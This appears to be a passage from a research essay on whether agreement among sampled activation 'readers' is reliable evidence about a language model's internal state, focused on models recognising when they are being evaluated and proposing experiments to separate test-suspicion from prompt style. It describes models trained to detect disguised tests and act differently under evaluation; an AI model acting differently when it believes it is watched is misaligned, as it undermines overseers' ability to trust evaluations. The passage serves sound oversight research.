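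This is a serious warning about oracles, but it doesn't settle whether agreement carries over, because Donnelly and colleagues didn't test an NLA or measure whether answers that recurred across samples were more often right. Their label is also imperfect. When the system prompt identified the model as one of the invented family, the symbol appeared in 99.7 percent of answers to MMLU but only 5 percent of answers to HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. Telling the model it was being evaluated raised the HarmBench figure to 94 percent, but on a set of tasks in which an AI agent may misbehave, it raised the figure only from 0.2 to 0.4 percent. A missing symbol may therefore mean that the model didn't apply the rule, in which case a good reader would appear wrong.

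A decisive version of the experiment would separate the model's suspicion that it is being tested from the style of the prompt. Researchers could teach a model, again through invented documents, that one company disguises its tests as casual messages and that another forwards exam-style questions from real customers. Hua and colleagues did something similar when they trained a model to treat any contact with an invented evaluation company as a test. The table shows how often readings should mention suspicion in each case.

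| Prompt | Model takes it for a test | If readings follow suspicion | If readings follow appearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam-style, ordinary source | Yes | Often | Often |
| Exam-style, from real customers | No | Rarely | Often |
| Casual, from the testing company | Yes | Often | Rarely |
| Casual, ordinary source | No | Rarely | Rarely |

The two explanations make different predictions only in the two middle rows, so only those rows can distinguish them. The researchers would need to confirm the model's suspicion without using a reader, for example by checking that both the symbol and some other trained behaviour appear. They should also train the reader on the original model, because a reader that had learned about the two companies could recognise a name in the text and work out the answer from it.

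The experimenters would then draw twenty readings of each activation and compare the claims about the text with the claims about suspicion. If both kinds of claim were right equally often at the same level of agreement, the value of agreement as evidence would carry over, at least for this model. If 94 percent of the high-agreement claims about the text were true but only 60 percent of those about suspicion, about fifty independent high-agreement claims of each kind would be enough to reveal the difference. Denamganaï suggests a companion test that keeps the transcript the same, changes the model's state by steering it, and samples the model's continuations to check that the state changed. This would rule out any explanation based on the text, although steering can produce activations unlike any in the reader's training data.
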